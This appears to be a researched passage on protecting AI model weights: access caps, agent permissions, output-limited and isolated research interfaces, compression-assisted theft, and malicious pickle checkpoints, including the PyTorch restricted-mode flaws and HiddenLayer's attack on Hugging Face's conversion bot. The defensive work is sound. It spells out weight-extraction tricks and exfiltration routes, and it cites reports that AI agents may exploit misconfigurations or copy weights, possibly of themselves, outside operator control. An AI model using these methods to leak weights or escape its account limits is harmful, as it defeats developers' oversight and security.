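At SL3, the 2024 study allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. It allows 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

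RAND based these numbers on expert judgement rather than theft statistics, and it isn't fully consistent about them. Its more detailed description of the output-limited system gives 50 accounts as an example of a suitable cap, half the figure in its list. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorized people falls to roughly the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

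Some simple arithmetic shows what they were arguing about. Suppose that each authorized person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account, independently of everyone else. The chance that this happens to at least one of n people is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 20 people that comes to about 2 percent a year, for 50 people about 5 percent, for 100 people about 10 percent and for 1,000 people about 63 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, and a skilled spy service would raise it by choosing its targets. But at any low rate the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of people with access, which supports the experts who wanted to cut that number deeply.

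The same arithmetic supports their opponents if every sensitive action needs two people, because one bad account is then no longer enough. Among 100 people, the chance that at least two go bad in the same year is about 0.5 percent, lower than the chance of one bad account among 20 people who can act alone. This holds only if approvers would refuse an improper request and one person's compromise doesn't lead to another's. RAND itself thought that better interfaces could ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, since an authorized person who can extract only a trickle of data is far less dangerous than one who can download the file.

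So the number of people with access is, by itself, a poor measure of a company's security. Twenty people with permanent read access could be a greater risk than 100 who need a colleague's approval and can take out very little. The caps are most useful for prompting a company to review who has access. If it finds 600 names on its list, it should ask what each person does with the access.

### AI agents as account holders

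An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks through software, for example by editing files and running commands. When an engineer starts one from her terminal, it normally runs under her login and can do whatever she can. If she can approve a colleague's conversion job, the agent can too. The log records her name either way, so investigators can't tell which of them acted.

A company can avoid this by giving each agent its own account and a set of rights for the task in hand:

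agent's rights = user's rights ∩ task's rights

∩ means the agent gets only the rights in both sets. It can't have rights the user lacks, or she could send it to fetch a file she isn't allowed to read. It also can't have rights the task doesn't need. For example, an agent that is speeding up the quantization script needs the source code and a test file, which can contain random numbers in the same layout as the real weights, so the agent never has to touch a checkpoint. The agent's rights end when the task ends, and any agents it starts get no more rights than it had.

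Agents should not act as second approvers. An engineer who controls both the request and the agent that approves it can approve the request alone, which defeats two-party control. Having someone else run the agent only partly solves this, because two copies of the same model may well miss the same problem.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave similar advice in ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test "super intelligence" agents, the government's term for highly capable AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its task requires. Where possible, they should run each task on machines that they use once and discard, and let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored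 gateway.

The agencies single out channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. An agent that did both could put a working copy, possibly of itself, beyond the operator's control. The agencies also suggest planting canaries, which are similar to decoy weight files, to reveal agents that have exceeded their limits.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices assume agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If that is right, telling an agent not to open the checkpoint folder is no substitute for giving it an account without permission to do so. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, excluding actions caused by an attacker who slipped instructions into its input. That distinction affects how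 a company reports an incident, but not how it should limit the agent's account.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that the danger from misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers or users intended, can be functionally indistinguishable from that posed by human staff. The paper covers models deployed inside government agencies and finds that insider-risk policies have not yet adapted. The comparison works well for permissions, since an account's limits restrict a model just as they restrict a person. It works less well for the rest of an insider-risk programme. Background checks and the threat of prosecution have no obvious equivalent for a model, and an agent can try thousands of file paths in the time a person takes to try one. With agents, a company therefore has to rely more on limiting what the account can reach and on being able to shut it off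 quickly.

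## How can researchers use a model without being able to copy it?

Most roles in the access table may run the model but not read its file. This protects the weights only if the program between these users and the file gives out much less information than the file contains. At SL3, RAND requires every interface to every copy of the weights to satisfy at least one of three conditions. A security team may reject any of the three as too weak, or add conditions of its own.

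| Alternative | What the user may do | What makes copying hard |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reviewed functions | Call a few functions that the security team has certified | Even many calls to these functions don't reveal the weights |
| B. Output limit | Run any code on the weights | So little data can leave that a copy would take years |
| C. Isolated network | Run any code and see any amount of output | The machines have no outside connection, and no storage device may enter or leave the room |

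Wednesday's testers need only A. Interpretability researchers will often need B or C. None of these options suits Tuesday's quantization job well, because that job outputs a complete model.

### Functions that return text

The simplest reviewed function takes text and returns the next token. RAND would also allow the function to return the model's score for every possible token, but the scores reveal more than the token does.

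Suppose the model's last layer turns a list h of 10,000 intermediate values into scores for 100,000 tokens by computing z = Wh. A user sees z for each prompt but never sees h or W. Every z is a weighted sum of the same 10,000 columns of W, so after somewhat more than 10,000 prompts, the user can work out which lists of scores are possible. That reveals the width of the layer, and W itself up to an unknown change of coordinates. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case, in which Carlini and colleagues extracted a model's final layer using only the access that customers have.

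In this example, the last layer holds 1 billion of the model's 500 billion weights, so the user has learned 0.2 percent of the model. A company can prevent this by returning only the chosen token, or make it harder by adding a little random noise to the scores, which RAND suggests at SL4.

### Functions for fine-tuning

RAND's forward and backward functions for fine-tuning, available only to trusted researchers, divide the work as follows:

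1. The forward function takes the input as embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for tokens, and returns the results of the model's final layer.
2. On her own machine, the researcher compares those results with the ones she wanted. She calculates how the error would change if each result changed slightly. These are the gradients for the final layer.
3. The backward function takes those gradients, works back through the layers and returns the gradients of the inputs. On the way, the server can calculate how to adjust each weight and make the adjustment itself.

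The researcher handles numbers only at the model's input and output. Each number mixes the effects of all the layers, which makes it hard to work back to individual weights. Nobody has shown that doing so is impossible, and RAND lists preventing weight extraction through gradients and ordinary outputs as an unsolved problem.

RAND gives two examples of functions that look harmless but leak the whole model. One returns a single weight by its position in the file, as a debugging tool might. Each call returns only 2 bytes, but a script making a million calls a second would have all 500 billion weights in under six days, and a reviewer looking for code that copies the file would find none.

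The other function lets the researcher supply her own loss function, the code that summarizes the model's errors as a single number for training to reduce. RAND doesn't describe the attack in detail, but it is simple if the code runs beside the weights and can read them. She writes a loss function that ignores the model's answers and returns the first weight as the "loss". On the next run it returns the second weight, and so on, which in the log looks like an engineer running many short training experiments.

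Reviewers have to check that a function doesn't copy the weights, and also work out what somebody could learn by calling it with any input, as often as the system allows. This is a good reason to keep the functions few and simple. RAND asks for interface code that contains as little outside software as possible.

### A training interface in commercial use

Researchers need unusual loss functions, and Tinker, a service from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, allows them. According to the company's *Tinker*, the user writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer without AI chips, while the company's machines hold the model and do the heavy computation. Tinker's main functions compute gradients, update the model, generate outputs from it and save it.

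Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains that Tinker does not send the user's loss function to the server. The server runs the model forward and returns the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that the model gave to each target token. The user's machine calculates the loss L from those numbers, and also how L changes with each of them. It sends the second set of numbers back, and the server does the rest. This works because of the chain rule. If ℓᵢ is the log-probability of token i and θ is any weight, then

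∂L/∂θ = Σ gᵢ · ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ, where gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ

The user's machine can calculate every gᵢ without the weights, and the server can calculate every ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ without the loss function. In one of the documentation's examples, the loss is the sum of the squared log-probabilities, so gᵢ = 2ℓᵢ. A token with a log-probability of −0.5 gives g = −1. That number is all the server needs from the loss function for that token, and the resulting gradient is exact.

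Under this arrangement, a loss function written to steal weights can't do so, because it runs on a machine that doesn't have them. The arrangement requires an extra forward pass. Thinking Machines says that training this way takes 1.5 times the computation of the built-in method and up to three times as long. Fireworks AI's *custom train step* describes the same division of work on another company's service, using Tinker's software.

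A later release of the interface, described in Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, adds a kind of custom loss that the server runs itself, in a single pass. This saves the extra work, but for a secret model it would bring back the problem RAND describes, so the company would have to control what the loss code could access.

Tinker spares its users the trouble of running large models, but it isn't meant to keep weights secret, since the models it offers are open-weight. One is Thinking Machines' own model, Inkling, whose full weights are on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes an export function that lets users download their results through a temporary link for each file. It also says that the service keeps a checkpoint until the user deletes it, unless the user has set an expiry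 time. A developer copying the design for a secret model would need to remove the export function and make checkpoints expire by default.

Tinker's fine-tuning method would also suit a secret model well. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with a 10,000 by 10,000 table W, the addition is the product of two thin tables, for instance 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000. Together they hold 320,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in W. A researcher could keep her own addition, which is of little use without the original model, but she shouldn't receive a merged file that combines it with the original weights.

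### Interpretability from a distance

A fixed set of functions is poorly suited to interpretability research. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible system. NNsight is the software on the researcher's machine, and NDIF is a shared service that runs large models.

The researcher writes ordinary-looking Python code, and NNsight records its steps as a graph instead of running them immediately. These steps might read a value from the model, do a calculation with it and put the result back. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which carries out the steps while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, the prompt is "The truth is the" and the researcher uses three lines of code to set three of the values inside layer 16 of a Llama model to 10. This flips the meaning of the model's output, for example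 from "truth" to "lie". The model's 8 billion weights stay on the server.

Several researchers can share one loaded model this way, because a graph changes the calculation for one request without changing the model itself. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that runs whatever code a researcher attaches to the model. That makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate running copy. In their tests, using a model remotely through NDIF was faster than loading it oneself for models with 3 billion weights or more, because NDIF had already loaded them.

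None of this keeps the weights secret. NDIF lists access to model parameters among NNsight's features, and users work with a copy of the parameters. That is fine for open-weight models, the only kind the system gives access to. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adapt the system for proprietary models and encourage them to try.

Rejecting every graph that reads the parameters would not be enough to prevent copying, because a researcher who can overwrite a layer's input and save its output can work out the layer's parameters. Suppose the layer computes Wx + b. If she sets x to all zeros, the output is b. If she then changes the first entry of x to 1, the output is b plus the first column of W. Repeating this for each position in a 10,000 by 10,000 layer gives her all of W and b in 10,001 readings, each of which looks like a normal interpretability experiment.

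A reviewer probably couldn't forbid this without forbidding the research. But the researcher would still have to get 100 million numbers out of the building for just one layer, and a limit on the amount of output doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the trick.

### How much output is too much?

Under alternative B, researchers may run any code they like on a server that holds the weights. The server has one connection for bringing code and data in and a second, very slow one for taking results out. RAND's example limits are 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour for the outgoing connection and, for all output together, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.

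For the 1 TB checkpoint, the sums are reassuring:

400 KB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 percent of 1 TB

Copying the whole file would take 285 years. (RAND also describes its limit as about 100 bits per second, which seems to be a slip, because 400 KB an hour is nearly 900 bits per second.)

RAND then suggests another arrangement, in which the accounts of approved researchers, perhaps 50 in all, each get a quota of 1 GB a month. A single account could take out 12 GB a year, slightly more than 1 percent of the full terabyte. Fifty accounts could take out 600 GB a year, 60 times the ceiling. If all the researchers worked together, or one intruder controlled all their accounts, they could take out the full terabyte in 20 months.

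A thief doesn't need the full terabyte, though. RAND recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, so 1 TB would count as at most 100 GB. This allows for 4-bit copies, partial copies and other ways attackers may find to reduce the size.

| Output allowed | Per year | Share of 1 TB | Share of 100 GB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 3.5% | 29 years |
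| One account, 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 12% | 8 years |
| 50 accounts, 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 60% | 600% | 2 months |

At the smaller size, even the 400 KB server exceeds the 1 percent ceiling. To stay under it, total output must be less than 1 GB a year, or about 114 KB an hour. If 50 researchers shared that equally, each would get 1.7 megabytes (MB) a month, roughly the size of one photograph.

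RAND offered these numbers as examples, and says that theft is discouraged by the time it would take rather than by any exact percentage. Needing eight years of steady copying is probably enough to deter one dishonest researcher, but two months is too short to deter an intruder who controls the quota system. Individual quotas therefore also need a shared ceiling, enforced somewhere that none of the 50 accounts can change. At SL4, RAND moves the limit into hardware, for example by using cables that can carry only so much data, and applies it to every connection instead of just the researchers' one. It suggests a ceiling of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, but says that the right figure needs more research.

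### What compression does to the limit

A January 2026 study by Brown and colleagues bears on whether a factor of ten is cautious enough. They tested how small a thief could make a model by accepting damage and repairing it with further training. Ordinary quantization can't shrink a model as much, because the small version has to work without repair. They measured the damage on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Both models they tested scored 26 to 27 percent on it when they started from random weights and got the same further training.

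| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

In the best result, shown in the second row, a model stored in 1.15 bits per weight lost less than two points. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Repairing the model took a billion tokens of text, about 0.01 percent of what its developer had used to train it. The larger model did much worse, but it got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the two sizes.

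Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B are much smaller than a frontier model, so it is unclear whether the result carries over. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 might shrink 160-fold. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't run a full evaluation of the compressed model, so it is too uncertain to plan around.

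If the 1.15-bit result held for the 500-billion-weight model, a thief would need about 72 GB, somewhat less than the 100 GB implied by RAND's factor of ten, though RAND said "at least" ten and preferred more. A company that wanted some room beyond the best published result might assume 50 GB, which halves every limit worked out above. The company also can't rely on making the weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, they estimated the gain at 3 to 10 percent.

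The paper's headline claim, that compression cuts the time for a theft from months to days, comes from a formula with assumed values, not from an experiment. In the scenario, an attacker has broken into the servers of a public chatbot with 1.8 trillion weights and smuggles them out inside the answers to up to 200,000 fake users. If each user gets ten pages of text and one image a day, and a tenth of that data can be stolen weights, the theft takes 118 days without compression and just under 4 days with 32-fold compression. But 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per weight, and the closest level tested, 0.58 bits, lowered the small model's score by eight points.

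Limiting output also slows theft. By the same formula, the compressed theft would take 188 days instead of 4 if the images were removed. Without compression, it would take 6,000 days. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance each day that the company notices. A thief would then have an 83 percent chance of finishing the 188-day theft undetected, and a 0.2 percent chance of finishing the 6,000-day one. The true daily chance is unknown, and it would presumably rise with the amount of data stolen, which the formula ignores. Still, the amount of data leaving the servers mattered even more here than the compression did, and the company controls that amount, unlike the compression.

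### Where output limits stop working

A small model with 7 billion weights takes up only 3.5 GB at 4 bits each. A server limited to 400 KB an hour could leak all of it in a year, and one researcher's quota would be enough to copy it in under four months. Keeping the loss below 1 percent a year would require a limit of 4 KB an hour, about two pages of plain text. RAND accepts that such limits may become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

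**Partial copies.** Many large models are mixtures of experts, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. RAND thinks a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of 100 GB would pass through the 50 quotas in two weeks. RAND doubts that 1 percent of a model's weights is useful to anyone, but adds this could change.

**Research that produces a lot of data.** If a layer has 10,000 intermediate values of 2 bytes each, recording it for one token takes 20 KB. A monthly quota of 1 GB then covers 50,000 tokens at one layer, or 500 tokens (about a page of text) at each of 100 layers. Researchers can stay within the quota by doing the analysis where the model runs and taking out only the result. NDIF already does this to save time. In one common experiment, researchers copy intermediate values from one run into another and measure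 how the model's preference between two words changes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues calculated that measure on the server and returned it without the intermediate values. RAND expects companies will need to build tools for this, partly so that researchers don't accidentally use up a month's quota.

Brown and colleagues assume that a chatbot user receives ten pages a day, which comes to 30 KB, or 11 MB a year. RAND's SL4 ceiling of 5 percent would allow 50 GB a year to leave a guarded site holding one copy of the 1 TB model, enough for about 4,600 users. A service with a million users would need more than 200 such sites. An intruder who controlled 20 of them could collect a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year.

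For a popular product, then, the limit has to allow for real demand, which is far above 1 or 5 percent. A cap set just above normal traffic can still help, because it makes a sudden rise in outgoing data easier to notice. Anthropic is one developer that has adopted bandwidth controls. Brown and colleagues mention two ways to tighten the cap. One, which they credit to Greenblatt, is to compress the model's answers before sending them. The other is to generate images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers with the language model's weights send out only text.

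### A room with no way out for data

Under Alternative C, researchers can run any code and print any weight to the screen, but only on a computer or network with no outside connection. RAND requires the company to disable USB, Bluetooth and similar links, and to make sure that nobody brings storage devices into the room or takes them out.

This relies on people being too slow to copy the weights by hand. At 4 bits per weight, each weight can be written as one of 16 symbols. Someone writing two symbols a second, day and night, would need nearly 8,000 years to copy 500 billion weights. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold all 250 GB, so security depends mainly on the searches at the door. RAND expects those searches to get harder as digital devices become easier to hide.

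Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose having outside auditors work in guarded rooms like those governments have long used. These auditors need to examine a model closely, but the developer can't supervise their employers. They would hand in their phones and belongings before entering. The room would block sound and radio signals, and staff would regularly inspect it for hidden devices. The proposal is partly a response to the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, after which companies might allow outsiders only to send the model text. The three think this is too little access for a good audit. They argue that text-only tests are unreliable at finding hidden biases and the inputs that make a model misbehave, and that interpretability work is almost impossible without access to gradients.

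They also suggest a milder version, a laptop with no ports that can only connect to the company's research system. The auditor can read the screen and type, but can't plug anything in. This is more convenient than a guarded room but much less secure, since someone working at home can film the screen.

Volkov and colleagues call their article an opinion piece and leave an analysis of the costs for later. They don't know whether working in such a room would slow an auditor down by 20 percent or by a factor of ten. RAND calls the isolated network promising for the most flexible research, but expensive and hard to expand.

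Researchers eventually have to take some results out of the isolated network. At SL5, RAND requires several people to approve anything that leaves a completely isolated network, and caps the total at 50 GB a month. That equals the 50 researchers' quotas combined, and is enough to take out a 100 GB copy of the model in two months if the reviewers miss it. Preventing theft therefore depends mainly on the review, and reviewers can check a chart or a page of statistics far more easily than a large file of numbers.

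### Keeping the weights inside the hardware

All three alternatives depend on the company controlling the machine that holds the weights. An intruder who controls the operating system can read a running model's decrypted weights from memory.

Confidential computing closes much of that gap. The chip sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the operating system and its administrators can't read. RAND includes it at SL4 and describes how it should work for a model. The key to the weights is created inside the protected area and never leaves. The area runs only code that the company has audited and signed in advance. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the response, but it can't output the weights or the key.

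This strengthens alternative A. It doesn't fit alternative B, where researchers bring their own code, unless the company audits and signs each script. It also can't correct a mistake in the audit. If the signed code includes a function that returns one weight by index, the hardware will protect that function along with the rest of the code.

In 2024, the protected areas in AI chips did not resist physical attacks, and the technology was perhaps not ready for everyday use. RAND included it in its report that year anyway because its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important. *AI Security Priorities*, an expert agenda from 2026, ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance among the tasks facing the field. Some of the agenda's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but the interests they disclose concern auditing and agent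 monitoring more than hardware.

The eighth item on the same list is a tamper-proof module for weights, which doesn't exist yet. Banks and certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already keep their most important keys in hardware security modules. These modules sign documents with a key but don't reveal it. RAND proposes a version for SL5 that would protect a whole model in the same way. It would store the weights, run them and fine-tune them, but have no function for giving them out. Its circuits would restrict which loss functions it accepts. RAND considers this far more robust than anything else in its study, since no person or group could reach the weights except through a few fixed operations.

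In 2024 RAND knew of no working example of such a sealed module, and it listed many open questions. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the modules would have to exchange data quickly without exposing it. During training they would also have to keep their weights in sync. A company adding servers for a new product needs more copies of the model, so a module must be able to pass its weights to another, and an attacker would try to pose as the receiving module. Researchers would want to change the model's structure and loss function, and each thing they are free to change is another possible way for the weights to leak. Sealing the weights also does nothing to stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers.

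## How can loading a weight file run hidden code?

The limits described so far apply to code that researchers knowingly run alongside the weights. A weight file in the pickle format can also contain code, because it is a list of instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file.

### Pickle as a small programming language

A pickle file stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When Python loads the file, it runs the instructions in order, using a stack to hold intermediate values. According to *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article by the security company Trail of Bits, the instructions have no conditions, loops or arithmetic. But the GLOBAL instruction can fetch a Python function by name, and REDUCE can call it.

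The following file prints a greeting and then rebuilds a list containing the number 1.

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL "builtins print" | Fetches Python's print function | print |
| MARK | Places a marker | print, marker |
| UNICODE "hello" | Adds a piece of text | print, marker, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Bundles everything above the marker | print, ("hello") |
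| REDUCE | Calls print with "hello" and keeps the result, which is empty | None |
| EMPTY_LIST | Adds an empty list | None, [ ] |
| BININT1 1 | Adds the number 1 | None, [ ], 1 |
| APPEND | Puts the number into the list | None, [1] |
| STOP | Hands over the top item | |

The word "hello" appears on the screen, and the program receives the list [1], just as it would from a clean file. An attacker would replace print with another function, such as the one that passes a command to the operating system. Hugging Face notes that a pickle can't contain new functions, only the names of functions the computer already has. This offers little protection, because one of those functions is exec, which runs any text as Python code.

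Python can't simply drop REDUCE, because harmless files need it too. Some objects can't be rebuilt from stored values alone, so Python lets a programmer name a function for the loader to call. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a library saves a tensor (a table of numbers) as an instruction to call the library's own function for reading weights.

A file can also call a function without naming it. Python keeps a registry that pairs code numbers with functions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a pickle can change this registry and then retrieve a function by its number.

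### What the hidden code can reach

PyTorch's torch.save function produces a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the archive contains a file of pickle instructions called data.pkl, a folder of raw numbers, and a couple of small items. In Monday's checkpoint, almost the whole terabyte would be raw numbers. An attacker only has to change data.pkl, and the model will still load and answer questions as before.

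When somebody opens the archive with torch.load, the hidden code runs inside the loading program and under the same account. It can read any file the account can read, use the same network connection, and collect credentials, including cloud keys, which programs often keep in their settings. Trail of Bits built a demonstration in which loading a PyTorch model listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server. If a researcher opened such a file in a folder of checkpoints, the code could send those out too, limited only by the time the transfer took.

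Attackers have tried this. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli loaded 12,973 models from Hugging Face in an isolated environment and recorded what each one did (*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, 2024). Fourteen, about one in a thousand, were malicious. Nine of those opened a connection that gave an outsider control of a command line on the victim's machine. The other five look like experiments. They did little harm, for example opening a web browser or printing "pwnd!".

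The code can also alter the model as it loads. Trail of Bits pointed out that such changes could depend on the time of day or the computer's name. A model could then load correctly on test machines but with altered weights on the servers that later run it. The file would be identical in both places, so comparing checksums would not reveal the change.

A malicious checkpoint can come from an insider. *BC-Breaking Change*, a November 2024 announcement by the PyTorch developer Mikayla Gawarecki, cites a case in which a ByteDance intern attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting hidden code into model checkpoints. Training programs reload checkpoints after every crash, so code in one of these files runs with the training service's rights. Anyone who can write a pickle checkpoint therefore has, in effect, the rights of every program that later opens it. A company that carefully limits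 who can read its weights may have been much less careful about who can write checkpoints.

### PyTorch's restricted mode

When PyTorch's weights_only setting is on, torch.load uses a stricter interpreter that imports nothing. Comments at the top of the interpreter's source file, *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, set out the main rules. GLOBAL may refer only to items on a fixed, approved list, APPEND works only on lists, and BUILD, which fills in an object's contents, works only on three types of object. The "hello" file would fail at its first instruction because print isn't on the approved list.

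| PyTorch version | Change to restricted mode |
|---|---|
| 1.13 (November 2022) | Available, but off unless the user turns it on |
| 2.4 | Warning that the default will change |
| 2.6 (early 2025) | On by default, with a fix for the flaw CVE-2025-32434 |
| 2.10 (January 2026) | Fix for a second flaw |

The first flaw became public on 18 April 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, states that attackers could run commands through torch.load even with weights_only on, in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. It seems to have arisen because torch.load passed files in a related format, TorchScript, to a different loader that didn't apply the restrictions.

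PyTorch 2.6.0 closed this route, so no release with restricted mode on by default had the flaw. The flaw affected people who had taken the precaution of turning the mode on themselves in an older version. Ji'an Zhou, who discovered it, made this point in the advisory that OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) reproduces. The flaw also made fixes in other projects ineffective. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, had fixed a malicious-model bug by turning weights_only on, but Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass* explains that this fix didn't work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0.

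Zhou also found the second flaw, the memory corruption mentioned earlier. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes two missing checks. The interpreter let SETITEM, an instruction that adds entries to dictionaries, run on other types of object. It also accepted files that declared a different amount of data than they held. Every version before 2.10.0 was vulnerable, including those with restricted mode on by default. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.10 on 21 January, six days before the advisory appeared.

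Since October 2025, PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* page has warned that restricted mode doesn't prevent a file from crashing or overloading the loader, and that memory corruption "might still be possible". The *torch.load* manual page lists restricted mode as the default but still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source. Restricted mode is much safer than ordinary pickle, but two serious flaws in under a year are a good reason not to rely on it alone.

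#### Files that restricted mode rejects

Some harmless models need functions that aren't on the approved list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered their models only as pickle files. Restricted mode blocked at least one model in 219 of them (15.4 percent). Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

When restricted mode refuses a file, PyTorch's error message explains how to approve the missing function. It also says that turning the mode off will probably work, but warns against doing so unless the file comes from a trusted source. A researcher with a deadline may give that warning little thought. Sometimes the library she uses has already turned the mode off. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a toolkit for processing text, did this in its own loading function. Anyone who followed the instructions for one of its models,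 which had more than a million downloads, would load it without that protection.

A company can override such libraries by setting TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1 on a machine, which makes every call to torch.load use restricted mode regardless of the settings in the calling code. Some models will then stop loading, and the company can handle those through a separate, more closely guarded process.

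PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to list the functions a harmless model would need, and blocks all others. In their tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8 percent of 252 harmless ones. It rejected the remaining harmless models, though the researchers had deliberately included hard cases as well as easy ones.

### A format with nowhere to put code

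Safetensors solves the problem by leaving out the instructions. A file has three parts: eight bytes that give the length of the header, the header itself, and the raw numbers. The header is in JSON, a plain text format for data. For a single table W with two rows and three columns of 16-bit numbers, it could be:

`{"W":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,12]}}`

The header gives the table's name, the type of number, the dimensions, and where the data start and end. It is 57 characters long, so the whole file is 8 + 57 + 12 = 77 bytes. The loader can check that six two-byte numbers fill 12 bytes. If somebody wrote "os.system" in the header, the loader would treat it as a table name.

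Kellas and colleagues consider safetensors secure, citing independent security audits. The format's simplicity also limits it. Casey and colleagues note that safetensors can't store a model's architecture or the state of its training, which is one reason developers keep using older formats. This is less of an obstacle for training checkpoints than it sounds, because momentum and variance are also tables of numbers. A developer could save them in safetensors and put the step count and the position in the data in a separate text file.

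The safetensors format protects the computer that opens the file, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the weights themselves. Someone who has trained a model to write insecure code for a particular customer can save it as a valid safetensors file. The model's behaviour still depends on who produced the weights and whether anyone has changed them since.

### Converting the old files

Converting a pickle file to safetensors still requires opening the pickle file. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer found a way to compromise a Hugging Face service that did this conversion for anyone who asked. Its report, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, describes the attack.

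A user could request a conversion by entering the name of any public repository containing a PyTorch model, including someone else's. The service downloaded the file, converted it, and used an official account called SFconvertbot to open a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or reject. The service loaded each model with an unrestricted torch.load.

HiddenLayer's researchers first tested a local copy of the conversion service with a model containing code that printed "hi". The code ran, but the conversion failed because the service compared the sizes of the old and new files and rejected differences of more than 1 percent. Their code ran inside the conversion program before the size check, so they had it replace the check with a harmless function. The altered model passed, and they submitted it to the real service, which converted it and opened a pull request.

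They then found the bot's access token, the credential that let it open pull requests, in the settings of the same container (a lightweight sandbox that holds one application). The container was also connected to the internet, which the researchers confirmed by having the model contact their server. An attacker could have sent out the token and used it to propose changes to any repository on the site under the official bot's name.

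The researchers also suspected that one malicious model could affect later users' conversions. To test this without touching other people's models, they built an imitation of the service on the same platform. The changes they made to it were still in place after they reloaded the page. An attacker could therefore have replaced the function that saved converted files and altered every model converted afterwards. If users converted private repositories, the attacker could also have stolen their tokens and accessed everything those tokens allowed.

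HiddenLayer did not take the bot's token. It said someone else might already have compromised the service, which would be hard to check because altered weights are hard to spot. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had each accepted some. One Google image model with an accepted change had 3.8 million downloads in a month, though HiddenLayer found no sign that the model had been compromised.

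*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that repository owners had not merged 83.5 percent of the conversion bot's pull requests, so most repositories offered a safe copy never adopted it. This suggests that HiddenLayer was wrong to claim that owners widely accepted the bot's changes without dispute. If the same share of all 42,657 contributions went unmerged, around 7,000 were merged. That is still a lot of models, including some very popular ones.

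HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could shut the service down or add safeguards, but did not report what Hugging Face changed. Turning on restricted mode would not have fully solved the problem in February 2024, because every version of PyTorch then available had the flaw that became public the following year.

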